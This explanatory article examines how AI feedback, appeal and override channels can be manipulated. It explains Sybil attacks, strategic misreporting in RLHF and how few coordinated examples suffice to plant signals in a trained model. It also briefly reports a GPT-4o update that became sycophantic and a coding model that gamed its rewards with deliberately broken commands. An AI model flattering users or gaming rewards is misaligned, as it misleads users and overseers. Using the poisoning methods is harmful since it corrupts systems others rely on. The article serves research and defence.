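# Manipulation of the feedback, appeal and override channels of AI systems

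## Feedback, appeal and override channels, and what counts as manipulating them

Organisations that run AI systems usually give people some way to correct those systems. Users can rate answers, report mistakes and appeal decisions, and staff can override recommendations. The organisations collect these inputs partly to change how the system behaves, so anyone who can submit dishonest ones may be able to change it too. In 2016 a street repair, along with navigation apps such as Waze, pushed heavy traffic past the home of Timothy Connor in Takoma Park, Maryland. Connor responded by posting false wreck reports on Waze at rush hour, according to Brasuell (2016), in *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods*.

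According to Waze's help page *Report traffic*, the company adds each driver's report to a shared map and uses it to improve routing nearby. A false report of a wreck can therefore divert other drivers. In *Waze Data Poisoning*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016) classed this practice as data poisoning. Waze disagreed that it was much of a problem. Its head of communications, Julie Mossler, told reporters that the next ten drivers would report that the accident wasn't there, and that the company suspends users it suspects of tampering, according to the Daily Herald. This is a spokesperson's account, and the correction she described depends on other drivers passing the spot and reporting the error. Those drivers can at least see whether there is a wreck. Most of what AI companies collect is opinion about an answer, to which other users can only add their own opinions.

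### The channels

A contestation channel is any way for people outside the development team to challenge or correct an AI system. Ratings, such as a thumbs-up, a star score or a choice between two answers, are probably the most familiar kind. Companies also infer ratings from what users do. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tracks how often programmers accept its model's suggested edits.

A report points out something the system should notice or remove, such as a wreck, a spam email or an abusive post. In a suggested correction, the user also supplies the right answer. Google Translate accepts such corrections, which is why it attracted so much suspicion in June 2019, when users found during the Hong Kong protests that it turned "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into a Chinese sentence saying "happy". Al Arabiya's *Hong Kongers alarmed by Google translation gaffe* (2019)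 reported that Google was looking into the cause and expected to fix it soon. Either tampering with suggestions or an ordinary fault in the model could explain such an error, and the output alone isn't enough to determine which.

An appeal asks for a second decision about a particular case. An override is an authorised person's decision to set aside what an AI system recommended. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes Amsterdam's parking enforcement, which has both. Cars with cameras read licence plates, and software checks them against a national parking register. If nobody pays within five minutes of the scan, a human inspector checks four photographs for a misread plate or an excuse such as unloading, and sends a colleague on a scooter if in doubt. Drivers who are fined have six weeks to appeal on a website that shows them the photographs, and an outside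 service will file the objection for free.

Formal complaints bypass the system and go to the company's management, a regulator or a court. People locked out of Facebook and Instagram often make these complaints because appeals to Meta don't help. In CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*, a Chicago teacher described an appeal that Meta rejected within minutes. The teacher and another banned user then paid for a Meta subscription that promises direct customer support, got no help from it, and complained to their state attorneys general.

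### Where an input goes

Many inputs change only one decision. A successful parking appeal, for example, cancels one fine. Amy Friend, who sells quilting patterns through Instagram, got a locked account back several weeks after contacting a television station, which took the case to Meta. Friend had also complained to the Massachusetts attorney general and a senator's office. Boston 25 News, in *Back in Business*, could not establish which of these worked. Either way, the remedy applied only to Friend, although a petition about the same kind of ban had more than 60,000 signatures. According to Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026), Meta increasingly leaves both the bans and the appeals against them to AI. The company says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human moderators.

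Waze reports affect other people more directly. They go straight into the data the software uses to compute everybody's next route, and no engineer has to approve or retrain anything.

Other inputs alter a rule. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the toy example of a lender whose model grants loans only to people with continuous employment, and counts anyone with a career break as lacking it. A refused applicant can object to the refusal, to the reasoning that produced it, or to the model as a whole. If an applicant whose break was parental leave objects successfully, the lender could grant that one loan, or it could write an exception for parental leave into the rule, which would benefit every later applicant in the same position.

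Scholars of legitimacy tend to want the broader remedy. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks for a credible second look at decisions, with remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". This is good advice for honest complaints, but it also increases the reward for dishonest ones, since a fabricated case that succeeds changes the rule for everyone. Amsterdam separates correcting outcomes from changing rules, though perhaps not as a deliberate defence. Human controllers can log flaws in a service system linked to the software developers, and their entries may lead to changes. Citizens' reports do not feed directly into that system, and Alfrink and colleagues found no provision for retraining the city's models on citizens' feedback.

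Inputs can also persuade a company to change its policy. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5 and cut most users off from the older model. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as a legacy option and later set its final shutdown for February 13, 2026. The campaign may also have influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which also serve people who took no part in it. OpenAI said it considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" while developing those models, according to Fortune (2026).

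### How ratings become behaviour

The remaining route is training, which matters most for chatbots. Preference learning means training a model on people's judgements of its answers, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and tune it on examples of ideal responses. They then give it prompts, rate its answers, and adjust it so that highly rated answers become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several "reward signals" (correctness, safety, whether users like the answer), and the weight given to each shapes the result.

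People cannot rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. In the standard version raters compare two answers, A and B. The reward model gives each a score, r(A) and r(B), and developers fit the scores so that

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 prefer A. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41 in A's favour. If one person then uses fifty accounts to cast fifty votes for B, the count becomes 60 to 90 and the gap becomes 0.41 in B's favour. Running many accounts to pose as many people is called a Sybil attack. Manipulating the ratings or labels that a model will later train on is called feedback poisoning, and spammers have tried it on Gmail's filter. The real effect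 of such votes is more complicated than this arithmetic, because a reward model fits many comparisons with the same parameters, so votes on one pair of answers also change its scores for others. Only experiments can show by how much.

User ratings can shift a model's behaviour even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company had also changed how the model used memory and fresher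 data, so the effect of the clicks alone can't be measured. The pre-launch checks relied partly on similar feedback. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are closely related to the signal that had helped cause the problem. Those results looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

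User reactions can change a model within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from use of its coding model, turns users' responses into reward signals, updates the model, then tests and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours. Training Cursor's separate autocomplete model on live use produced a version that makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers who had never rejected a suggestion also got fewer.

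Jackson and colleagues regard real users as a safeguard. Their model did learn to game its rewards by emitting deliberately broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the developers were discarding those examples without a penalty. But the researchers argue that people who need working code are hard to fool, and that each such trick amounts to a bug report. This seems right for ordinary customers, but it assumes that they are the ones responding. Two features of the set-up would still make it harder for an outsider to manipulate the training. The signal is noisy enough that training needs large batches, so a handful of accounts would have little effect, and each new version has to pass a set of tests before release.

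The data a company keeps about a rating affects whether anyone can later detect manipulation. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets OpenAI use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. This protects the user's privacy, but it would also make it harder to notice later that fifty ratings came from one source, unless the company checks for that before removing the link.

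### Demands and ordinary feedback

Some scholars would object to grouping a thumbs-down with a lawsuit. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "contestation" for explicit demands on identifiable people or institutions that can be held to account. This excludes feedback buttons, consultations and co-design, because they offer input without calling anyone to account. It also excludes quiet evasion of an algorithm.

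To see how such demands play out, they gathered 87 candidate cases from the AI Incident Database (a public record of AI harms), earlier studies and the press, and kept 43 in which identifiable challengers made concrete demands. Three researchers coded each case for who challenged what, how the institution replied and what resulted. The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' and professional bodies, and sometimes regulators. Institutions mostly resisted, by denying responsibility or harm, narrowing the routes for complaint, defending the algorithm, withholding information, or conceding a little and delaying the rest. Some challenges won relief for one person, some got the system repaired or withdrawn, some led to wider reform, and some changed almost nothing. Britain's A-level grading algorithm, which caused obvious harm and had a ready alternative, was dropped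 in the same year the protests began. In 2017 Idaho settled a dispute over its formula for Medicaid budgets, but in 2026 it had still not fully carried out the settlement.

The sample leans towards famous disputes because it comes from public sources, as the authors acknowledge. It also can't show how often people fake a challenge, since the researchers were looking for something else. But in one case, a user complained about harmful advice from the chatbot of NEDA, an American eating-disorder charity, and one of the charity's vice-presidents accused the user of making it up. The organisation admitted the problem only after public scrutiny and confirming evidence. Accusations of manipulation are easy to make and useful to whoever runs the system.

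The distinction Pi and colleagues draw is sensible for studying accountability. It matters less for manipulation, which depends on whether an input changes the system, and a thumbs-down can do that as surely as a formal demand. Someone trying to skew a system will also pick whichever channel takes the least effort. The law treats the channels differently (in the EU, for example, people have a right to contest some automated decisions), but they share some weaknesses.

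### Telling manipulation from its neighbours

Manipulation means using a channel with false, duplicated or covertly coordinated input in order to change the system's behaviour. Capture is lasting control of a channel by one group, whose input then counts for far more than its share of those affected. Neither is the same as honest bias, in which sincere people acting separately lean the same way, or as the collective pressure that unions and consumer campaigns apply in the open. Four questions help to sort a given case:

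- Are the participants real and distinct people?
- Is the input truthful, or sincere where there is no fact to check?
- Is the coordination open?
- Do the other people affected have a comparable voice?

Using fake accounts, false statements or hidden coordination normally counts as manipulation. Unequal influence over a system is different because it can arise without anyone doing anything wrong. Leofante and colleagues mention the complaint that Uber's algorithm for banning drivers ignores bias in customers' bad reviews. Those customers are real and may well be sincere. In Amsterdam, civil servants told Alfrink and colleagues about "reporting inequality", in which affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often than poorer ones and get better service than is fair. Some were therefore wary of tying system changes to individual reports, while others thought such changes were fine when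 they benefit most residents.

Measures against fake accounts can give some users more influence than others. The social network X introduced a downvote for replies and limited it to paying subscribers to keep bots out. Social Media Today's *X adds comment downvotes to improve algorithmic ranking* reports that this leaves the button to about 1% of users. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, presented it mainly as a way for people to tune what they see, but also hoped it would supply signals for ranking replies. If those signals affect everyone's ranking, a measure against Sybil attacks will have restricted the channel to a small and unrepresentative group.

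The harder cases give mixed answers.

| Case | Real and distinct? | Truthful? | Openly coordinated? | Comparable voice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gig workers jointly refuse low-paid jobs | Yes | Yes | Often only in part | The platform has far more power; customers have little say |
| Fans campaign to keep an AI model | Mostly, as far as anyone knows | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| A group reports posts that do break the rules | Yes | Yes | Often not | No, if it reports only opponents |
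| A seller pays for favourable reviews | Usually | Sometimes | No | No |

Researchers call what the workers do algorithmic collective action. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) describes it as users jointly contributing, withholding or deliberately structuring their data to steer a model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on "data strikes", and *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) points to a list of recorded efforts by artists, gig workers and contract workers. Withholding is easy to defend. Couriers who turn down badly paid orders together, hoping that the dispatch algorithm will offer more, make no false statement, because they really are refusing the work. Supplying doctored data would fail the test of truthfulness, however good the cause.

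Gig workers find it harder to organise openly because they have reason to fear retaliation from platforms. They also face a legal risk, according to *Designing Individualized Policy and Technology Interventions to Improve Gig Work Conditions* (2023). American platforms mostly classify them as independent contractors, so courts can treat joint action on pay as an illegal cartel. The paper argues for an exemption. A campaign that publishes its aim but conceals its members' names seems defensible, since the platform knows what is happening to its data and why. The technique alone won't show whether a campaign is legitimate, because the same coordinated data could serve a union or a fraud. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism that most research looks for the best attack and neglects who is attacking. Defences don't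 distinguish between attackers either. Earlier work cited in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* found that differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, can also frustrate collective action.

The #Keep4o campaign was public, and its participants seem to have been sincere, but they may not have represented other users. Fortune called GPT-4o's advocates a small group, and people content with the newer model had little reason to start a hashtag. This doesn't make the campaign manipulative, but it does give a company reason to ask other users before changing a model's manner for everyone. Review campaigns raise the same problem with higher stakes. In 2021 Google removed roughly 100,000 reviews of the trading app Robinhood that protested its intervention during a wave of Reddit-driven share buying.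 Wirzburger (2026) argues in *What Review Bombing Tells Us About the Future of Dissent* that labels such as "inauthentic" lump dissent together with abuse, and that platforms can't decide for users which facts about a company should count. Critics reply that such floods of reviews confuse shoppers who want to know whether the product works. Steam, the games shop, sets aside reviews from periods it judges "off-topic" by default but lets shoppers switch them back on. When the reviewers are real and their grievance is public, this loses less information than deleting the reviews.

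Mass reporting means many accounts reporting the same target together so that a moderation system acts against it. If the posts do break the rules, each removal is correct, and a moderator reviewing them one at a time will find nothing wrong. Enforcement is still skewed, because the group leaves other violations unreported. A platform could search for the same violations among accounts that nobody has reported, which is more promising than discarding accurate reports. Amsterdam took a similar approach to rubbish, running a pilot that used cameras to look for it, partly to offset the louder complaints from richer districts.

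Payment alone doesn't show that feedback has been manipulated. AI companies pay contractors to rate answers, and Amsterdam sometimes compensates citizens for taking part in consultations because otherwise the usual volunteers turn up. Neither payment has to depend on what the person concludes. A seller who pays for five-star reviews makes the payment depend on the rating and hides this from readers. A harder case is a seller who secretly recruits only satisfied customers and lets them write whatever they like. The reviews are real and sincere, but readers still get a false picture because they don't know who chose the reviewers.

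## Theory: whether any way of combining feedback can resist strategic users

Even without fake accounts or secret sponsors, a system that combines people's opinions can reward a real person, acting alone, for misstating what they want. Suppose a chatbot company asks seven users whether its model should be terse, warm or formal by default, and a tie leaves the current setting, terse, in place. Three vote for terse and three for warm. The seventh likes formal best and terse least. If this user votes honestly for formal, the model stays terse. If they vote for warm, warm wins by four votes to three, and they get a default they prefer to terse.

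### The voting theorems

A different voting rule could remove that temptation, but it would create others. The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured this in 1961, and Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) proved it independently. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that turn everyone's ranking of the options into one winner without using chance. Suppose at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. Then either the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their first choice, or it is not strategyproof, meaning that a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

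Both conditions matter. When only two options can win, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the less-liked option can only help that option. When everyone's preferences lie along one scale, such as the length of an answer, taking the median of their preferred values is also strategyproof.

Companies rarely ask users for rankings, but Gibbard's 1973 result also covers other ballots, such as stars or grades. It's harder to say what makes one of these ballots false, since nobody has a true number of stars in mind. Gibbard showed instead that a voter's best ballot can depend on how the others vote.

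Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. Any such rule that is strategyproof must be a lottery over rules that each either let one person's ballot decide the outcome or can choose only between the same two options. The best-known example is the random ballot, in which the organiser draws one ballot to decide the outcome. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, and then it alone decides. The rule treats voters equally, but one eccentric among a hundred voters gets their way one time in a hundred. Gibbard thought the rule left too much to chance.

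These theorems don't show how often somebody could gain by lying, or whether they would notice the chance. The seventh user had to know that the vote was tied, and somebody clicking a thumbs-down in a chatbot doesn't have that kind of information. Some lies work without it, though, and preference learning is vulnerable to one of them.

### Raters who misstate their preferences

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the voting results to RLHF. Earlier work they cite found that standard RLHF implicitly combines raters' preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Voters can exploit this rule by ranking their favorite's strongest rival last, even if they don't think it is the worst.

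In their setup, k raters each judge n pairs of answers that the developer picked in advance. A rater's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and the raters differ in their weights. Their choices follow the same formula as a standard reward model, so a rater who slightly prefers one answer will still sometimes choose the other. A strategic rater chooses as if their weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by doing this, whatever the other raters report. The developer wants the model that gives raters the highest average satisfaction.

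Raters can easily exaggerate their preferences under this formula. Someone who slightly prefers one kind of answer but picks it every time appears to have a very strong preference.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show with a small example that this can benefit a rater. Two raters judge answers on two features, such as brevity and warmth. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer a is moderately brief and moderately warm, while answer b is briefer but has no warmth.

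| | Answer a (brevity ½, warmth ½) | Answer b (brevity ¾, warmth 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honestly | ½ | ¾ |
| Second rater, honestly | ½ | 0 |
| True total | 1 | ¾ |
| First rater, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | ¾ |
| Total that the developer sees | ½ | ¾ |

If both raters are honest, the developer picks a. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the developer picks b. The first rater's satisfaction then rises from ½ to ¾, and the second rater's falls to zero.

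This defeats a published method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises total satisfaction. The researchers built a similar example against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off rater. In it, the first rater pretends to hate warmth and so appears to be the worst off under answer a, and the method switches to b to raise that rater's satisfaction.

A single liar can do much more damage than this. In another of their examples, all raters but one care about a feature that only answer a has. The remaining rater cares slightly about something in answer b, which also has a lot of a third feature that matters to nobody. This rater claims to care about the third feature as strongly as the method allows, and the developer picks b. The liar gains a little satisfaction, and the others lose all of theirs. By making the liar's gain smaller, the researchers can make the trained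 model almost arbitrarily bad.

This example depends on the other raters having mild opinions. Their weights add up to only the maximum strength that the method allows one person, so one person at that maximum can outweigh all of them. If each of the others felt as strongly as the liar claimed to, one lie wouldn't be enough. So the result is a warning about channels where most people have mild opinions. These may well include chatbot ratings, since most users have little reason to care about any particular answer.

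Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. They consider one prompt with a list of possible answers, where each rater gets a satisfaction of 1 from their favourite answer, just under 1 from their second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. The training method takes in these preferences and picks an answer, so it acts as a voting rule. If nobody can gain by lying to it, then by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem it must either be a dictatorship or always choose between the same two answers.

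A dictatorship does badly when the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictator's favourite then produces a total satisfaction of about 1, while the second choice would have produced about k. A rule limited to two answers does even worse if all the raters agree on a third. Using chance doesn't help either. Suppose each rater has a different favourite but they all share a second choice, which would produce a total of nearly k. Following a randomly drawn rater gives an answer that pleases one person, and rules limited to two answers will almost always miss the shared second choice if the list of answers is long enough.

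With ten raters, then, a strategyproof method can fall to a tenth of the best possible result, and with a thousand raters to a thousandth. Even picking one rater at random and following their choice guarantees this much, as long as no answer has negative value to anybody. These figures are worst cases, and the result would be much better with raters who agree about most things, such as whether a piece of code runs. The theorem rules out a better guarantee for every possible mixture of opinions, but some methods could still work well when opinions have some structure.

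### Medians and extra accounts

The median can resist strategic users because it ignores exaggeration. Suppose five people share a chatbot and want its answers to be 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8 sentences long. The mean is 5.6. If the last person claims to want 20, the mean becomes 8, the length they actually wanted. The median, or middle value, is 5 in both cases. Someone who wants more than the median can't raise it by asking for even more, and asking for less can only lower it. This makes the median strategyproof, provided that each person is less happy the further the outcome is from their ideal.

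Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to preference learning. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), uses each rater's comparisons to estimate the weight that rater gives each feature, with a margin of error. It takes the median weight for each feature across raters, scores each candidate model using the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow, and picks the highest-scoring one.

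The guarantee requires satisfaction to be a weighted sum of known features, as before. The developer must also be able to set each feature independently, so that making an answer warmer never forces it to be longer. The best model then has each feature at its maximum if the median weight on it is positive, and at its minimum if the median weight is negative. A rater who wants more warmth, in a group whose median weight on warmth is negative, can't change this by exaggerating that preference. The argument fails if features are linked, because a false claim about one feature can then influence another. Features of real answers are linked; for example, a more thorough answer is usually longer.

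If everybody's reported weights were known exactly, the method would be exactly strategyproof under these assumptions. Since it has to estimate them, some incentive to lie remains, of order √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per rater. The size of this incentive also depends on how well the developer's chosen comparisons cover all the models that lying might produce, not only the best one.

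With k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater, the loss in average satisfaction is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The first term shrinks as raters join, but the second grows unless each rater also supplies many more comparisons. With 100 raters and 10 features, each rater would have to judge about 100,000 pairs to bring the second term down to 1, ignoring constants and the coverage factor. The true loss may be much smaller than this upper limit, but a chatbot user who rates two responses a month gives far less feedback than the theory requires.

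The first term also has a problem, because it relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as more raters join. The proof appears to assume this for any spread of opinion without extreme outliers, but it is true only if opinions are balanced around their average. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike a feature (a weight of −0.1) and 40% badly want it (a weight of +1). The average weight is 0.34, so the model that maximises average satisfaction has the feature. The median is −0.1, so the median rule removes it, no matter how many raters take part. The rule ignores exaggeration, but it also ignores real strong preferences because it can't tell the two apart.

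Other researchers have designed payments that make honest feedback worth a rater's while. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

None of this helps against extra accounts. Suppose that instead of exaggerating, the person who wants 8 sentences creates three fake accounts that also ask for 8. The wishes are now 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 8, 8 and 8, so the median rises from 5 to 7, halfway between the two middle values. A fourth fake account would raise it to 8. The random ballot has the same weakness. Someone with one of 100 accounts has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. If they add 50 fake accounts, they hold 51 of 150 and their chance rises to 34%. The theorems above take the list of voters as given, and a strategyproof rule protects only against false statements by the people on it.

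John Douceur of Microsoft explained in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* why it is so hard to keep one person from posing as many, which he called a Sybil attack. He considered computer networks whose members know each other only through messages. One way to check that many accounts belong to different people is to test them all at once with a task that uses up resources, such as a computing puzzle. But someone with ten times the resources of the weakest member can pass as ten people, and if the tests happen at different times, the same resources can serve for any number of accounts. Letting existing members vouch for new ones fails once enough of the existing members are fake. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination.

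A chatbot company is better placed than these networks because it issues the accounts itself, which makes it the authority. But an account that needs only an email address is weak evidence of a separate person, and stricter identity checks burden honest users.

### How large a group has to be

Moving a median all the way to a chosen value takes slightly more accounts than there are people on the other side. Moving a machine-learning model can take far fewer, because the model learns what to do with each kind of input, and a group can pick a kind for which others supply little data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) gives a theory of how large the group must be. It was written with gig workers and consumers in mind, but the mathematics also applies to fraud.

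In their model, a platform trains a classifier, a model that assigns labels to inputs. Each person contributes one example, made up of an input x and a label y. A fraction α of the population forms a group and alters its examples according to an agreed plan. The platform sees a mixture of the two:

training data = α × (the group's altered data) + (1 − α) × (everyone else's data).

The group wants to plant a signal. Its members alter their inputs in a particular way, for example by adding a hidden watermark to a video, and attach a label they want, such as "high quality". They succeed if the trained classifier gives that label to inputs with the watermark. The measure of success, S(α), is the probability that it does so when somebody adds the watermark to an ordinary input. If the platform trains the best possible classifier for its data, then

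S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ.

Here ξ is the proportion of everyone else's inputs that already look like the altered ones, so it is small if the signal is rare. Δ is the largest lead that any other label has over the group's label among those lookalikes.

The bound comes from comparing the support for each label at each altered input. The group supplies α times the input's frequency in its own data, all with the label it wants. Everyone else supplies (1 − α) times the input's frequency in ordinary data, and within that portion some other label leads the group's label by at most Δ. The classifier picks the label with more support, so the group loses only where the others' lead is at least as big as its own contribution. Summing over all the inputs where this can happen gives the amount the formula subtracts from 1.

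If one in a thousand ordinary inputs contains the signal (ξ = 0.001) and the competing labels are as unfavorable as possible (Δ = 1), a group with 1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. If one in ten ordinary inputs contains the signal, the group needs half the data for the same guarantee. Broad changes therefore take far more data than narrow ones. A group that wants to tilt all of a model's answers can't rely on a rare signal, so ξ is 1, and against unanimous opposition the formula guarantees nothing until the group has more than half the data. Contested questions take less. If the group's preferred label trails by only 2 percentage points everywhere (Δ = 0.02), 10% of the data is enough to succeed at least 82% of the time.

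Hardt and colleagues use a number ε to measure how far a real classifier falls short of the best possible one. It is 0 when there is no shortfall and at most 0.5. The full bound replaces Δ with ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε), which grows with ε, so a badly trained model is harder to control. This formula is from the 2024 revision, which corrected an error in the original's treatment of ε that Etienne Gauthier had pointed out.

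If members cannot change labels, the group can add the signal only to examples that already have the label it wants. Success then also depends on p, the lowest probability of the wanted label for any ordinary input. With a perfect classifier, the amount subtracted from 1 becomes ((1 − p)/(pα)) × ξ. If p is 0.1, the group needs 9% of the data instead of 1% to get the 90% guarantee in the rare-signal example.

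Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict which of ten IT skills each résumé showed, and repeated this more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes. The group inserted an unusual formatting character into its résumés and relabelled them with a chosen skill. The researchers then added the character to every résumé in the test set and counted how often the model predicted that skill. The group succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Groups that couldn't change labels needed about 10% of the résumés that had the chosen skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, they could get the skill onto the model's list but couldn't reliably make it the top prediction.

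The other results also fit the theory. When the researchers scrambled some of the labels, which weakens the competing signals, groups that couldn't change labels had much more success with the top prediction. More rounds of training helped the group, and the spacing of the character hardly mattered. But the platform in these experiments didn't look for strange characters or odd labels, and a company that cleaned its data could have removed this signal easily. The experiment is good evidence of what a few coordinated examples can do to a model whose owner isn't looking for them.

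The bound also gives only the least success the group can expect, so a low value doesn't mean that the platform is safe.

A group of real people also has to recruit its members. In a simple model that Hardt and colleagues borrow from economics, taking part has a cost c for each member, while outsiders still get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining makes sense only if S(α) is greater than c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, the group must already be succeeding more than 40% of the time before a selfish person would join. Above that level the group sustains itself, but somebody has to bear the early losses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, add that a member's gain depends on how much the platform's prediction is worth. If a promotion on the platform is worth $100 and the signal is rare enough, members can expect at least $50 each. One person with many fake accounts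 doesn't have to recruit anyone, so Sybil attacks are probably a more common threat than large secret alliances.

### Training methods, mistakes and rivals

The size a group needs also depends on how the platform trains its model. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) examines training methods that protect minorities. Ordinary training does well on average but can serve small groups badly. One remedy is to train a rough model, give more weight to the examples it got wrong, and train again. A small group planting a signal contradicts most of the data, so the rough model gets its examples wrong and the second round gives them more weight. Suppose the group has 1% of the data, the rough model errs on 10% of all examples and 90% of the group's, and the second round counts errors five times. The group's examples then carry about 3.3% of the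 total weight.

In experiments on artificial data and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, small groups did better against these methods than against ordinary training. Groups above about 20% of the artificial data, or 10% of the images, did worse, because the rough model had already learned their signal and the second round no longer boosted it. So a company that uses these methods to hear from neglected minorities may also amplify small coordinated groups.

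They also tested a method that keeps changing which parts of the data it emphasizes until the platform stops it. The group's success varied widely from one round to the next. It fell to zero when the platform stopped at the point of highest accuracy on separate data that the group hadn't altered.

*Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to groups in which some members follow the plan incorrectly. It also repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong places. When members of a group with 0.5% of the data got both the text and the labels wrong often enough, the group's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. Wrong text alone did little harm to groups of that size or larger.

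One comparison shows that members who make mistakes can hurt a group more than members who don't take part. A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate beat a group twice as large with a 40% error rate. The larger group had more members who followed the strategy correctly (0.3% of the data against 0.225%), so the bad examples must have interfered with the good ones. Karan and colleagues mention infiltrators as a possible source of bad examples. Sybil attacks have another advantage, because a script running fifty accounts makes fewer mistakes than fifty volunteers.

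A second group can interfere in the same way. In the experiments in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, as summarised by Karan and colleagues, two groups that used the same signal for different labels both did much worse. In one case, two groups that used different characters and different labels also ruined each other's chances, perhaps because the model treated the characters as similar. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives a formula that bounds a group's success when any number of groups act. At each altered input, a group's own examples are weighed against everyone else's, and another group's examples can help or hurt it depending on which label they favour. The bounds held in tests on classifiers trained on artificial data and on altered US census data.

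Relying on rival manipulators to cancel each other out would be unwise. Two groups that want opposite answers to the same question may do so, but groups that plant different signals in different places are unlikely to interfere with each other. If one group is better organised than its rival, the rival's failure doesn't protect anyone else.

A group needs information about other people's data to use any of these formulas. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows what a group can learn before acting. Members pool their unaltered data and treat it as a sample of everyone's. From this sample and the total number of people on the platform, they can calculate a minimum level of success that holds with high probability. This helps them decide whether altering their data is worth the risk of penalties.

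The margin of error in each estimate depends on the number of members, not their share of the platform. At 95% confidence it is about 12 percentage points for 100 members, who make up 1% of a platform with 10,000 users, and 1.2 points for 10,000 members, who make up 1% of a platform with a million. The larger group can plan much more accurately, so Gauthier and colleagues suggest that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to groups with the same share. This comparison holds only for equal shares, and recruiting 10,000 people is much harder than recruiting 100. Their calculation also assumes that the members resemble the rest of the population, so a group of activists could misjudge its chances if it assumed everyone shared its views. The 2026 framework relaxes this assumption by adding a penalty that grows with the difference between the members and the population.

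### How a chatbot's feedback differs

Neither line of theory describes how a chatbot learns from its users. In the résumé experiment, the participants wrote both the input and the label. A chatbot user writes the prompt, but the model writes the answers, and the user can only approve or disapprove of them. A group therefore can't directly teach the model an answer that it never gives. But it can pick unusual prompts whose answers hardly anybody else rates, which is the equivalent of a rare signal. Channels that accept suggested corrections, such as Google Translate's, are closer to the theory because the user also supplies the answer.

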